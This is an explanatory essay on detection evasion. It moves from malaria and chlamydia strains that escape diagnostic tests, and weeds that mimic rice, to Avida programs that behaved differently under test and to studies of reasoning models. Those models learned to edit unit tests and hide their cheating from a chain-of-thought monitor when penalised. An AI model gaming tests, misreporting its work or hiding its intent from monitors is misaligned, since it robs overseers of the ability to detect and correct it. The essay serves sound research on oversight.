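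Eritrea introduced rapid malaria tests that detect the protein HRP2 in 2006. In 2014, its malaria programme began to receive reports of patients whose parasites were visible under a microscope but whose rapid tests were negative. Investigators found nothing wrong with the tests or how clinics had stored them. *Major Threat to Malaria Control Programs by Plasmodium falciparum Lacking Histidine-Rich Protein* (Berhane, Anderson and colleagues, 2018) reports on 50 patients with confirmed falciparum malaria, examined at two hospitals in March 2016. The parasites lacked the *hrp2* gene in 21 of 26 patients at Ghindae (80.8%) and in 10 of 24 at Massawa (41.7%). The HRP2 test missed all 31 of these infections and none of the other 19. These rates don't describe the whole country, because the team chose hospitals in a region that had already reported many false negatives.

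The largest survey in neighbouring Ethiopia covered far more people and found lower rates. In *Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia*, Feleke, Reichert and colleagues (2021) gave two rapid tests to each of 12,572 people with symptoms of malaria at 108 health facilities near the borders with Eritrea, Sudan and South Sudan. Both tests detected HRP2, and one also detected the falciparum version of lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme the parasite uses to get energy from sugar. Of the 2,714 people with any positive result for falciparum, 361 were positive only for LDH. After checking a subset of samples for the genes, the team estimated that HRP2 tests would miss 9.7% of falciparum infections because of *hrp2* deletions. The regional estimates were 14.9% in Tigray, 11.5% in Amhara and 1.1% in Gambella.

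According to Feleke and colleagues, the WHO's minimum criterion for changing a country's tests is that deletions cause more than 5% of infections to go undetected. A threshold above zero makes sense because the alternative tests also have faults. Berhane and colleagues report that most manufacturers had difficulty making LDH tests that reliably detect low numbers of parasites, so a country that switches too early could miss more ordinary infections than it gains by detecting those with deletions. Ethiopia moved away from HRP2 tests in 2022. *A Countrywide Survey of hrp2/3 Deletions and kelch13 Mutations Co-occurrence in Ethiopia* found complete deletions of both genes in about 22% of 233 samples from seven regions. The samples and methods differ too much from those of the border survey to infer a trend.

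### Whether testing caused the spread

The genomes contain fairly direct evidence that something recently favoured *hrp2* deletion in Ethiopia. When a mutation has spread quickly and recently, its carriers share a long identical stretch of DNA around it, because reshuffling between parasites hasn't had time to break the stretch up. Feleke and colleagues measured this with a statistic that is 1 when all carriers have the same surrounding stretch and falls towards 0 as the stretches diverge. Around the *hrp2* deletion, it was still 0.968 at the end of the 28,000 base pairs they examined. It dropped quickly around the intact gene and around *hrp3* deletions. The team concluded that *hrp2* deletion had spread recently from a single origin, while *hrp3* deletions were older and had probably arisen several times.

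This pattern is evidence of selection but doesn't identify the cause. In Peru, *P. falciparum* parasites without *hrp2* were present by the late 1990s and became more common even though clinics diagnosed malaria mainly by microscope. Microscopy detects the parasite whether or not it makes HRP2, so testing can't explain that rise. Feleke and colleagues list other possible advantages. Parasites without the genes may cause milder illness, so fewer patients seek treatment, or they may pass more easily between people and mosquitoes. Selection may also have acted on neighbouring genes that the same deletions removed.

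*Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009* (Woldearegai, Krüger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 74 infections from before rapid tests were in wide use. Two (2.7%) lacked both genes, and another 21 (28.4%) lacked only *hrp3*. So rapid testing did not create these deletions, and some other force or chance had already made *hrp3* deletion common. It is harder to tell whether *hrp2* deletion has since become more common. With 2 cases in 74, the true rate in 2009 could have been from under 1% to about 9%. Most of the 2009 samples also came from the south-west, while the later survey found its high rates in the north. In Gambella, the only south-western region in the later survey, the estimate was 1.1%.

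Eritrea offers the most relevant before-and-after comparison because it withdrew HRP2 tests in mid-2016. Mihreteab, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Epidemiology of mutant Plasmodium falciparum parasites lacking histidine-rich protein 2/3 genes*, analysed 715 infections from nine health facilities in 2019 and found *hrp2* deletions in 9.4%. Rates at the Ghindae and Massawa hospitals had been far higher three years earlier, but neither had enough patients to supply samples in 2019. The closest comparison within one area is for the zone of Gash Barka, where the measured rate fell from 10.8% in 2013–14 to 6.4% in 2019. A fall would be expected if testing had been keeping the deletion common, but the team notes that differences in sampling and laboratory methods could also explain it.

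Someone infected with both intact parasites and parasites with the deletion tests positive because of the intact ones, and treatment then kills both. The deletion therefore protects a parasite mostly when no intact parasites share its host, which happens more often where malaria is less common. Woldearegai and colleagues report that deletions are much less frequent in West and Central Africa, where transmission is high, than in the Horn of Africa. But genetic tests can miss parasites with the deletion in mixed infections, which could also explain the difference.

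The evidence makes testing a probable cause of the recent spread of *hrp2* deletion in the Horn of Africa, though not the only possible one. The case is weaker than for chlamydia, where researchers could compare counties that used different tests and then watch the strain decline after the tests changed.

### Weeds that resemble rice

Barnyard grass (*Echinochloa*) is one of the worst weeds of rice paddies. Farmers have long pulled it up by hand, with their own eyes as the detector that must tell its seedlings from rice. The weed is a true mimic, like a cuckoo's egg. Biologists call this kind of resemblance Vavilovian mimicry, after the Russian botanist Nikolai Vavilov, who argued that weeding and seed sorting had made some weeds resemble crops.

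Ye and colleagues (2019), in *Genomic evidence of human selection on Vavilovian mimicry*, compared the growth and genomes of barnyard grass that resembles rice and barnyard grass that doesn't, both from the Yangtze basin in China. The mimics' shoots grow more upright, like those of rice seedlings, while the non-mimics' shoots spread outwards. The genomes indicated that the mimics evolved from non-mimics about a thousand years ago and went through a period when few plants left descendants. Regions with signs of selection included *LAZY1*, a gene that affects the angle at which shoots grow.

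These results support the view that selection in paddies favoured upright plants long before herbicides existed. They can't show directly that weeders did the selecting, because upright growth might also help a plant compete with rice for light in a crowded field. But hand weeding explains why the grass would come to look like rice at the seedling stage in particular, when farmers decide what to pull up.

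Weeders can learn, so their detection is less fixed than a laboratory test. But they can only be so strict, because a farmer who pulls up every doubtful seedling loses rice, much as a warbler that rejects too many eggs loses some of its own. Herbicides kill weeds without anyone having to recognise them, so they have selected for plants that survive the treatment, whether or not those plants look like rice. *Genomic insights into the evolution of Echinochloa species* analysed 737 samples of barnyard grasses and related millets from 16 rice-producing countries and found several mutations in the molecules that herbicides attack.

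### How cheap the escape has to be

In all three cases, people removed what they detected, and the targets could become harder to detect through heritable changes. A simple model in which all strains compete for the same hosts gives the most they can lose in the process without being outcompeted.

Let *c* be the share of infections that people test, and *r* the share of onward transmission that treatment prevents. Assume that the test detects every ordinary infection. Compared with an infection that nobody treats, the average ordinary infection then spreads at a rate of 1 − *cr*. A strain that lacks the tested feature never gets treated, but the loss may reduce its ability to spread by some share *s*, which leaves it a rate of 1 − *s*. It gains on the ordinary strain when

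*s* < *cr*

If clinics test 40% of infections and treating a detected infection prevents half of its onward transmission, then *cr* is 0.2. A strain that escapes the test will outspread the ordinary strain as long as the escape reduces its ability to spread by less than 20%. If the reduction is 10%, the ratio of escape to ordinary infections grows by a factor of 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125 with each round of transmission. Starting from one infection in a thousand, the escape strain would reach half of all infections after about 59 rounds. If clinics tested 80% of infections, the factor would be 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 and the same rise would take 17 rounds. Wider testing helps more patients, but it also makes the escape strain spread faster.

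This calculation assumes that the detector stays the same. The new strain spreads as long as detection leads to removal often enough to outweigh the disadvantage that comes with escaping. If clinics stop using the test, the strain loses its advantage but keeps that disadvantage, so it declines.

Losing 377 base pairs of DNA evidently did the Swedish strain little harm. *Co-evolution of genomes and plasmids within Chlamydia trachomatis* found that the missing piece came from the first predicted gene on the plasmid. Researchers have linked the plasmid to the bacterium's ability to cause disease, yet the strain spread across Sweden without that piece, and seems to have done so quickly. *Chlamydia trachomatis samples testing falsely negative in the Aptima Combo 2 test*, a report on a later strain in Finland, cites an estimate that the Swedish strain emerged between 2000 and 2002, about five years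 before its discovery.

Barnyard grass probably took much longer than the pathogens to evade detection. A pathogen strain can escape a test completely by losing a stretch of DNA in one mutation, whereas a weed has to change its shape, and each small change only improves its chance of being overlooked. Both face the same kind of selection pressure, but the speed of evasion depends on whether one change that does the organism little harm is enough.

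### Why a second target changes the outcome

Suppose the test detects two features and doctors treat a patient if either is present. A strain that has lost one feature is still detected as often as before, so the loss brings no benefit. If the loss also lowers the strain's rate by 10%, its rate in the model is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, against 0.8 for the ordinary strain, and it declines. Selection therefore can't produce a strain that escapes the test one loss at a time.

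A strain that loses both features at once also escapes, but such strains should be far rarer. If each loss happens independently in one of a million bacteria, both happen in one of a million million. Losing both features also slows the strain's spread. If each loss cuts its rate by 10%, the rate is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, barely above 0.8, and the strain would need over 550 rounds of transmission, instead of 59, to grow from one in a thousand to half of all infections.

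In 2008, Abbott and Roche both redesigned their chlamydia tests by keeping the original target and adding a second. Abbott's new target is elsewhere on the plasmid, while Roche's is a gene on the chromosome. The difference could matter because a second target protects best when no single change can remove both. A strain that lost its whole plasmid would escape both of Abbott's targets but would still have the gene that Roche's test detects.

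Berhane and colleagues cite a mathematical model of malaria with the same result. In the model, using only HRP2 tests strongly favoured parasites without *hrp2*, while using tests that detect both HRP2 and LDH did not favour them at all. LDH is also harder for the parasite to lose, because the parasite depends on it for energy.

But HRP2 tests already had two targets in a sense, because many of them also react to HRP3. A parasite that lacks only *hrp2* may still make enough HRP3 to turn the test positive. The second target failed because so many parasites had already lost it. Over a quarter of parasites in the Ethiopian samples from 2009 lacked *hrp3*, and those parasites needed only one more deletion to escape detection. Woldearegai and colleagues suggest that *hrp3* deletions made it easier for *hrp2* deletions to spread in this way. The Eritrean survey of 2019 fits this idea. Of the 67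 infections without *hrp2*, 54 (81%) also lacked *hrp3*, compared with 244 of the 644 infections with *hrp2* intact (38%), though common ancestry could account for some of the difference. The argument about two losses at once therefore holds only if both features are nearly universal when testing begins.

Targeting an essential part of an organism doesn't guarantee detection either, because that part may still vary enough to defeat a narrow test. A widely used chlamydia test, Aptima Combo 2, detects part of the bacterium's essential protein-making machinery. In 2019, laboratories in Finland found a strain that the test missed because of a change in one letter of the genetic sequence it targets. *Sensitivity, specificity, inclusivity and exclusivity of the updated Aptima Combo 2 assay* (Unemo, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) describes this strain and three others with different single-letter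 changes nearby.

The manufacturer added a second region of the same molecule to the test. In the team's evaluation, the updated version detected all 170 samples of the four strains and 486 of 488 samples of ordinary chlamydia, with no false alarms among 202 samples that contained neither chlamydia nor gonorrhoea. The lack of false alarms is encouraging, because a second target could easily have increased them. The evaluation is weaker evidence about future escapes, because the manufacturer already knew which changes the update had to cover.

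It is also unclear whether testing helped these four strains to spread. Ordinary mutation can cause a test to start missing infections, even without selection by the test. Steensels and colleagues describe many such cases, including one from their own laboratory in Belgium. In the winter of 2012–13, the laboratory found influenza A in 31% of its positive samples and influenza B in 69%, although influenza A was more common in the national figures. Its test for influenza A was missing one of the circulating types because of a one-letter mismatch. As in Halland, the cause could not have been found from the laboratory's own results, and the staff identified it by using a different test. They have since been replacing all their single-target tests with multi-target ones.

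## Simulated organisms that behaved differently when tested

Abbott and Roche redesigned their chlamydia tests after a strain the tests missed had spread through much of Sweden. Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, had to redesign a test twice within one experiment, because the population of computer programs he was testing evolved a way past each of the first two versions. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes the episode in a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs.

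### A test to stop programs from getting faster

The organisms live in Avida, software that Ofria helped to create in 1993 for experiments on evolution. As Ofria and Wilke explain in *Avida*, each organism is a program, typically 50 to 1,000 instructions long, that runs on its own simulated processor and copies itself one instruction at a time. Occasionally a copying error, or mutation, replaces the right instruction with a random one. The world has a fixed number of places, so a new organism often overwrites an old one, and programs that copy themselves quickly tend to take over.

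Avida also runs a program's processor faster if the program reads numbers from its environment and outputs the result of certain calculations on them. The numbers are normally random, as *Selective pressures on genomes in molecular evolution* notes for similar experiments.

Ofria was studying how such organisms cope with high mutation rates. The organisms can evolve to perform more of the rewarded calculations, or they can become more robust, so that a typical mutation does less harm. He wanted to study robustness alone, so he tried to block every mutation that made an organism replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

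Replication rates stopped rising at first, as expected, but later began to climb again. Ofria eventually realised that the test environment supplied the same input numbers every time, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they read those numbers. In the population, where the numbers varied, they replicated faster than their ancestors. These organisms count as deceivers because their behaviour in the test made fast replicators look like slow ones, which kept them alive.

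Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the ordinary ones. This helped, but replication rates still rose. The organisms now performed the rewarded calculations only some of the time. An organism that performed a calculation half the time had a 50% chance of not performing it during the test. The system tested a program only when it mutated, so a mutant that passed the test once could make exact copies of itself that were never tested.

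Longer testing would have reduced this problem without removing it. Suppose the system had run each mutant ten times and deleted it if any run was fast. A mutant that performed the calculation half the time would have passed about once in a thousand attempts, but one that performed it a tenth of the time would have passed 35% of the time. The second mutant would have gained less speed after the test, so stricter testing would have limited the benefit of evasion and favoured organisms that performed the calculation less often.

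Ofria succeeded when he replaced the separate test environment with tracking in the population itself. He followed replication rates along each line of descent and immediately eliminated any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors. An organism could then survive only by not replicating faster, as he had intended. He could do this because Avida can measure replication directly. AI developers can't measure deception in the same way, and may not be able to undo the harm from a deception discovered only when the system is in use.

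### Why no organism had to understand the test

A very simple mechanism is enough to make the organisms seem to recognise the test and play dead. One of Avida's instructions compares two stored numbers and makes the program's next step depend on whether they are equal. A mutation can put this instruction where the numbers used in the test happen to stop the program from replicating.

Most mutants like this are probably useless. But among the mutants that replicated faster than their parents in the population, Ofria's system deleted those that were also fast on the test numbers and kept those that stalled on them. The program doesn't have to represent Ofria, the test or the threat of deletion. No organism learned from being caught, because the system deleted the ones it caught.

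Once a line of organisms stops replicating whenever it reads the test numbers, later mutations can also speed up its replication on other numbers without changing its test result. This would explain why replication rates stayed level for a while and then kept rising, although the published account doesn't trace the mutations involved.

*Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) presents the episode as an early example of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while its developers are testing it and badly once they can no longer stop it. Bostrom's AI works out that good behaviour under test will serve its goals. Ofria's organisms behaved differently in tests without any such reasoning, so behaving differently when tested, as some language models also do, isn't by itself evidence of a plan.

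### How much weight the anecdote can bear

This is a researcher's account of an event in his laboratory, not a controlled study. Lehman and colleagues sent a call to mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, with the contributors as co-authors. They describe the accounts as first-hand and fact-checked, but for this one they give no number of runs, no comparison population and no code from an organism that evaded the test. They chose the anecdotes for being surprising, so the collection can't show how often populations evade tests.

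Ofria had told the story before, to the science writer Carl Zimmer, and the two versions differ somewhat. In Zimmer (2005), Ofria simply wanted to see what would happen if he stopped the organisms from adapting, and they stopped processing numbers when tested. This version leaves out both revisions of the test. It also places the episode "not long ago", whereas Muehlhauser traces it to research published in 2001. Both versions share the central claim that the organisms came to respond differently to the numbers used in the test.

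The research reported in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001) was itself controlled. It used 40 pairs of populations, each pair descended from one ancestor and kept in identical environments apart from the mutation rate. The anecdote about the test shows only that evasion can evolve. A similarly controlled comparison of populations under fixed inputs, random inputs and no test could have shown how reliably it evolves.

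Even so, this is the closest case so far to the developer's position. Ofria revised his test when he found that organisms were getting through, much as a developer improves a monitor after finding new cheats. He took some time to notice what was wrong, even though he could inspect every instruction of every organism.

The pressures match too. The ordinary environment kept rewarding speed while the test removed organisms that showed it, just as the developer's timing script rewards fast results while the monitor penalises one way of getting them. Another anecdote in the collection suggests that this conflict matters. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune were evolving neural networks that had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The experiment always alternated the two, and networks evolved that ignored the objects and just reversed their last response. Randomising the order solved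 the problem at once. Ofria also randomised his inputs, but his organisms still benefited from any extra speed that got past the test. Evasion offered the networks no comparable benefit, because once the order was random they could score well only by learning.

Other researchers in the collection patched their scoring rules with mixed results. GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty software, once made a sorting program return an empty list, which the tests counted as correctly sorted. When another project limited processor use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever. Lehman and colleagues report that patching the scoring eventually produced proper repairs in these cases. Physicists looking for low-energy arrangements of carbon were less successful. Their first search put all the atoms at a single point. After they patched their energy model, the next result violated a different physical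 law, and they ended the collaboration.

### A population of models under repeated testing

*Evolution of Alignment and Values* describes a simulation in which the experimenter sets the quality of the test, so it can show how the outcome depends on that quality, which anecdotes can't. The simulation covers the longest of the three time scales, on which developers build new models from earlier ones that did well. An expanded version of the study appeared in April 2026.

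Each simulated AI model holds 50 beliefs from a pool of 3,000. Each belief consists mainly of two numbers, an *alignment signal*, which is its contribution to the test score, and a *value*, which is the good or harm it does in the world. A belief is deceptive if its signal is positive and its value is negative. In the basic version, each test question activates a random tenth of the beliefs, and a model's score on the question is the average signal of the activated beliefs it holds. The model's test score is its average over all questions. Its true value comes from the values of its beliefs and doesn't affect whether it reproduces.

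Each generation has 300 models. The program fills the next generation by picking parents at random, with a probability proportional to e^(*kF*), where *F* is a model's test score and *k* is the strength of selection. At the usual strength of 5, a model that scores 0.2 more than another has about 2.7 (e^1) times as many offspring on average. Offspring are exact copies unless the experimenter switches on mutation, which typically gives each belief a 1% chance of being swapped for another from the pool. A run lasts 100 generations.

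The simplest runs have no mutation and vary the correlation, ρ, between signal and value. At ρ = 0.8, a fairly good test, deceptive beliefs could still become established throughout the population, and how many did so varied between runs. This follows largely from the set-up. Signals and values follow bell curves centred on zero, so the share of deceptive beliefs in the pool is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

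On average, 25% of a starting model's beliefs are deceptive at ρ = 0. At ρ = 0.8 the share is still about 10%, or about 5 beliefs out of 50, give or take 2. Selection acts on whole models, so a model with a good overall score can carry several deceptive beliefs. Since offspring are exact copies, the descendants of one or a few starting models take over, with whatever deceptive beliefs those models happened to have.

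Later runs divide the beliefs into benign, neutral and deceptive groups. Benign and deceptive beliefs have the same average signal, 0.7, but opposite average values, 0.7 and −0.7. Neutral beliefs have an average signal of 0.2 and an average value of 0.1. With mutation on, raising selection strength from 1 to 15 lowered the average value slightly, from −0.058 to −0.083. The starting conditions again account for most of this. The pool was 30% benign, 30% neutral and 40% deceptive, which gives an average value of −0.04. Selection on test scores removes neutral beliefs but can't distinguish the other two groups. If it removed every neutral belief and left the others in their original ratio, the average value would be −0.10.

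### What reduced deception, and what the model assumes

The April 2026 version then compares several changes to testing with a baseline without them. In the *adaptive test*, new questions target deceptive beliefs that have become common. On its own, this lowered true value by 0.060 and had no clear effect on test scores. *Better evaluators* gradually raise the correlation between signal and value. On their own, they reduced the deceptive share of beliefs by 4.4 percentage points but cut test scores by 0.101. Mutation alone raised test scores by 0.150.

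Combining all three reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value by 0.122, while test scores stayed close to the baseline. This is probably because better evaluators make harmful beliefs score badly and mutation supplies beneficial ones to replace them. Without mutation, selection can only choose among the combinations of beliefs the starting models had.

The reduction is modest. About 42% of the pool counts as deceptive under the mix of beliefs listed for these runs in the earlier write-up, partly because many neutral beliefs have slightly negative values. Unless the baseline ended far below that level, most of the deception remained after the combined treatment.

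The runs also don't show that all three changes are necessary, because the study didn't test them in pairs. Mutation and better evaluators might have worked as well without the adaptive test. In the earlier write-up's settings, the combined runs also had more frequent updates than the single-change runs, and their evaluators had a target correlation of 0.95 instead of 0.9. Some of the extra benefit may therefore have come from better evaluators alone. The differences are statistically significant, but this means only that rerunning the simulation would probably produce them again.

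The claim that better evaluators reduce deception is close to an assumption of the model, because raising the correlation between signal and value means, by definition, that harmful beliefs tend to score worse. The simulation can show how quickly a population responds and what happens to its test scores, but it can't show that real evaluators would improve in this way.

A more serious limitation is that no belief can become harder to detect in response to the test. Mutation only swaps beliefs for others in a fixed pool, so deceptive beliefs with strong signals can spread, but new ways of hiding deception can't arise. The April version leaves to future work a simulation in which models actively try to score well regardless of their true value. Ofria's organisms, by contrast, evolved a new behaviour after he improved the test, performing the rewarded calculations only part of the time. The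 belief simulation therefore probably overstates how well better evaluators would work against deceivers that can adapt.

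## Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

When a language model writes out its reasoning, training can change what it writes about cheating separately from how it cheats, which was not possible with the simulated models. Language models often write that they are about to cheat, so developers have a second model read the reasoning and flag such statements. In early 2025, OpenAI tested what happens when training also penalises the flagged reasoning.

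### What a monitor gains from seeing the reasoning

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues first studied a training run in which the monitor had no influence on the reward. On each coding task, the model, then OpenAI's most advanced, had to add a feature to a codebase so that every unit test passed (unit tests are short programs that check whether code works). It discovered two hacks that worked on nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other caused the tests to be skipped.

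Both hacks left recognisable text in the code, so the researchers could count them with a simple search and compare the count with what a monitor had flagged. The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker OpenAI model instructed to look for cheating. It caught 60% of these hacks when it was given only the monitored model's actions and outputs, and 95% when it was also given the reasoning. Most of the difference came from the hack that ended the program early, for which detection rose from 40% to 93%. Detection of the other hack rose from 80% to 97%.

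The extra detections did not come with many more false alarms. One of the two hacks appeared in 81% of the transcripts the monitor flagged when given actions alone, and in 77% of those it flagged when given the reasoning too. Some of the remaining flags were also correct, since the monitor was meant to flag any kind of cheating. Because the search covered only two hacks, nobody knows how many others the monitor missed.

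### Training an agent against its monitor

For the experiment, the team trained a less advanced model in the same kind of coding environment. The model received a small codebase with some failing unit tests and earned its reward by making every test pass. The prompt told it not to edit the tests or the software that ran them, but the researchers deliberately left it able to do so.

The team counted a solution as cheating if it passed every test in its final form but failed at least one after they undid the agent's changes to the tests. This check never affected the reward, so it worked as a held-out detector. It missed other kinds of cheating, such as writing the expected answers directly into the program, so it gave only a lower bound on the amount of cheating. From reading transcripts, the team judged that editing the tests was the hack the agent learned most easily.

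In the baseline run, any solution that passed the tests earned the reward, and cheating rose steadily. The team again used GPT-4o as the monitor but now showed it only the chain of thought. Halfway through training, the monitor caught almost every cheat. It did better without being updated because the agent increasingly wrote down what it intended to do.

In the other run, a solution earned the reward only if it passed all the tests and its reasoning didn't trigger the monitor. The monitor stayed fixed, so selection acted only on the agent. The penalised agent cheated less than the baseline and solved more tasks properly. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's detection rate fell to nearly zero.

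This supports the growth reading of "subtler", since undetected cheating became more common than it was without the penalty. The monitor caught nearly all the cheats in the baseline run, whereas the penalised run had fewer cheats but almost all of them escaped detection. Honest solutions also became more common, so the penalty shifted probability from open cheating partly to honest work and partly to cheats the monitor couldn't see. OpenAI's own summary, *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), puts more weight on the bad part of the result and says that the penalty doesn't stop most of the misbehaviour.

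The cheats had not become subtle. The agent was still editing tests so that they passed trivially, which anyone reading its code could have seen. As with the African cuckoo's egg, whether the deception succeeded depended on what the detector could compare. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that hacks this simple got through only because their monitor never saw the agent's actions. They add that more complicated hacks may be hard to carry out without written reasoning, though they expect doing so to become easier as models improve.

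### Why the penalty helped at first

Early in training, the penalised agent produced more genuine solutions than the baseline agent and cheated no more often.

The team checked this by using the same monitor as a filter. Each agent wrote up to 32 solutions to a task, stopping when one passed the monitor, and the team looked at that solution. This comparison is fairer because a developer who doesn't train against a monitor can still discard what it flags. Even with the filter, the penalised agent was ahead early on. About a quarter of the way through training, its rate of accepted cheats began to rise quickly, while the baseline agent's stayed at the same low rate.

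Filtering can leave a developer with no answer. By the middle of training, the baseline agent cheated so often and so openly that it frequently failed to produce any acceptable solution in 32 attempts. The penalised agent could always produce one, but a solution that passes the monitor may still be a cheat.

The earlier arithmetic on crude and subtle cheats shows why the good phase might come first if subtle cheats start out very rare. Suppose 60% of answers are still honest attempts that earn 0.4 on average, but only 0.1% are cheats the monitor misses and the other 39.9% are cheats it flags. In each round of training, each kind of answer grows in proportion to its score, which is 0 for flagged cheats and 1 for missed ones. The flagged cheats disappear after one round, and honest attempts take nearly all of their share. But missed cheats outgrow honest attempts by a factor of 1 / 0.4 = 2.5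 per round. After three rounds they are still only about 2.5% of answers, far below the 40% that were cheats at the start, but after seven rounds they are about half.

Real training is less lopsided than this because the agent also gets better at honest work, so its honest attempts receive more reward. Baker and colleagues note that the final balance depends on which behaviour is easier to learn and better rewarded. In their experiment, hidden cheating didn't displace the genuine solutions.

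A developer with a reliable measure of cheating could stop training before hidden cheating takes off, and would then have a more capable agent that cheats no more than the baseline. Baker and colleagues could have done this because they had planted an easily detected way to cheat. Nobody has such a measure for ordinary tasks, and a developer who watched only the monitor would see few flags both before and after hidden cheating took off.

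### Google's accidental penalty

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a similar effect in a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes the results. Over the course of training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common (both relative changes). The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

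These figures don't quite agree. If the solution features track the number of hacks, then every 100 hacks at the start had become 126 by the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and mentioned hacks would have fallen from about 89 to 80. That is a drop of only a tenth, while hacking-related terms fell by 61%. The model may have mentioned its hacks more briefly, or the solution features may be only a rough guide to how much it hacked. The rise in the unmentioned share doesn't depend on the solution features, so it is the most reliable of the three results.

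Google also examined a comparable run from after it had hidden the reasoning from the penalty. In that run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training, so the direct pressure on the reasoning probably caused the decline in the first run. The comparison is less informative about the 26% rise in hacking features. Hacking can increase during training without any penalty on the reasoning, as it did for OpenAI's baseline agent.

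The effect was much weaker than in OpenAI's experiment, and the model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its hacks at the end. This may be because the penalty was milder or the run shorter. But nobody at Google was trying to produce the effect, so it is better evidence that hidden hacking can arise in ordinary development.

### Repairing only the flaws that a monitor flags

A developer who catches a model cheating can fix the flaw that made the cheat possible, without penalising the model for what it wrote. OpenAI did this for both of the widespread hacks in the run with its most advanced model. After researchers noticed each hack, they fixed the bug that allowed it, and the hack soon almost disappeared.

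Baker and colleagues warn that even repairing the flaws a monitor flags may exert a weak selection pressure. They tended to investigate and repair those flaws, but if the model sometimes hacked without any sign of it in its reasoning, the flaws behind those hacks would stay open and the hacks would keep earning reward. Training could then gradually reinforce them. The team had found no evidence of this and described the pressure as very small.

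There is a good reason to expect it to be weaker than a penalty. A penalty takes the reward away from one flagged answer at a time, so another answer that exploits the same flaw and escapes the monitor still earns full marks. A repair takes the reward away from every later use of the flaw, including uses that the monitor would have missed. To stay profitable, a hack has to escape every time, or at least until the run ends. Suppose a model exploits one flaw 100 times and the monitor has just a 5% chance of flagging each use. The chance that it flags none of them is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. (The calculation assumes that someone investigates every flag.)

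However, the chances of catching each use of a hack are not really independent. A monitor may fail to recognise one whole type of hack and so miss every use of it. Selective repair would leave the flaws behind such hacks in place, much as the Swedish clinics went on treating every chlamydia strain except the one their tests couldn't detect. A developer could find and repair some of these flaws in other ways, for example by reading a random sample of transcripts that nobody had flagged.

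### The advice not to train on reasoning, and its price

OpenAI concluded from its experiment that developers should not put strong training pressure on the reasoning of their most advanced models. The baseline agent cheated more than the penalised one, but it cheated openly, so its developers could find the problem and fix it. With the penalised agent, they would have lost that warning and gained a modest improvement in performance. OpenAI recommended extreme caution even with light pressure, because it is hard to tell when a model begins to hide its intent.

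In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz turned the advice into a general rule that developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the signal they use to detect misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues made a milder recommendation in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), which had authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), among others. They described the ability to monitor reasoning as useful but possibly fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

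Following the advice has drawbacks, which Baker and colleagues call a monitorability tax. The developer gives up the extra genuine solutions that the penalty brought early in training. Raw reasoning may also be unfit for users to read. For example, a model asked for help with a dangerous chemical may go over the relevant facts in its reasoning before it refuses. If the developer wants to show users the reasoning without training it to be presentable, a separate model has to summarise or clean it first. Shorter reasoning would make a model cheaper and faster to run, but it would give the monitor less to read. A summariser can't resolve that conflict, so the developer may have to accept a slower or slightly weaker model.

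Training may also shape a model's reasoning even when the reasoning isn't graded. Baker and colleagues point out that when users see summaries of the reasoning before choosing between two answers, their choices can put training pressure on the reasoning itself. Training the final answers to follow a usage policy may affect the reasoning too, since the same parameters produce both.

### Where developers stand in 2026

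OpenAI has followed the advice as a matter of policy. Its researchers Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, call monitoring reasoning an important part of the company's safety strategy. Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning either, and Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the accidental run as an example of why. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic relied little on its models' reasoning when it argued in its risk report that they were safe, so preserving the ability to monitor that reasoning was not a top priority.

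Having a policy has not been enough to prevent accidents. OpenAI built an automatic system to look for graders (models that score transcripts during training) that could see the reasoning, and found them in the training of several models it had already released. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the transcripts for one of these models, GPT-5.4 Thinking, and that similar errors at Anthropic affected 8% of RL episodes for Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos.

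OpenAI found no clear damage. Letting the graders see the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores, and the models' scores on monitorability tests stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained one of the models, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on its monitorability score. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, and estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused.

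The remaining concern is about rare events. Suppose a model mentions a wish for power in one in a thousand of the affected transcripts, and the grader marks down only those. The model could learn to leave out such remarks while every average that OpenAI measured stayed the same. Redwood's reviewer thought there was only a small chance, perhaps 3%, that the training had suppressed signs of misaligned goals in this sort of way. Such signs would, however, be the most valuable thing a monitor could find. OpenAI's researchers also ran several experiments, most with more affected samples than the released models had, in which various amounts of RL did not change particular properties of the reasoning. The reviewer found this compelling for the properties tested, but noted that others might change at a different speed.

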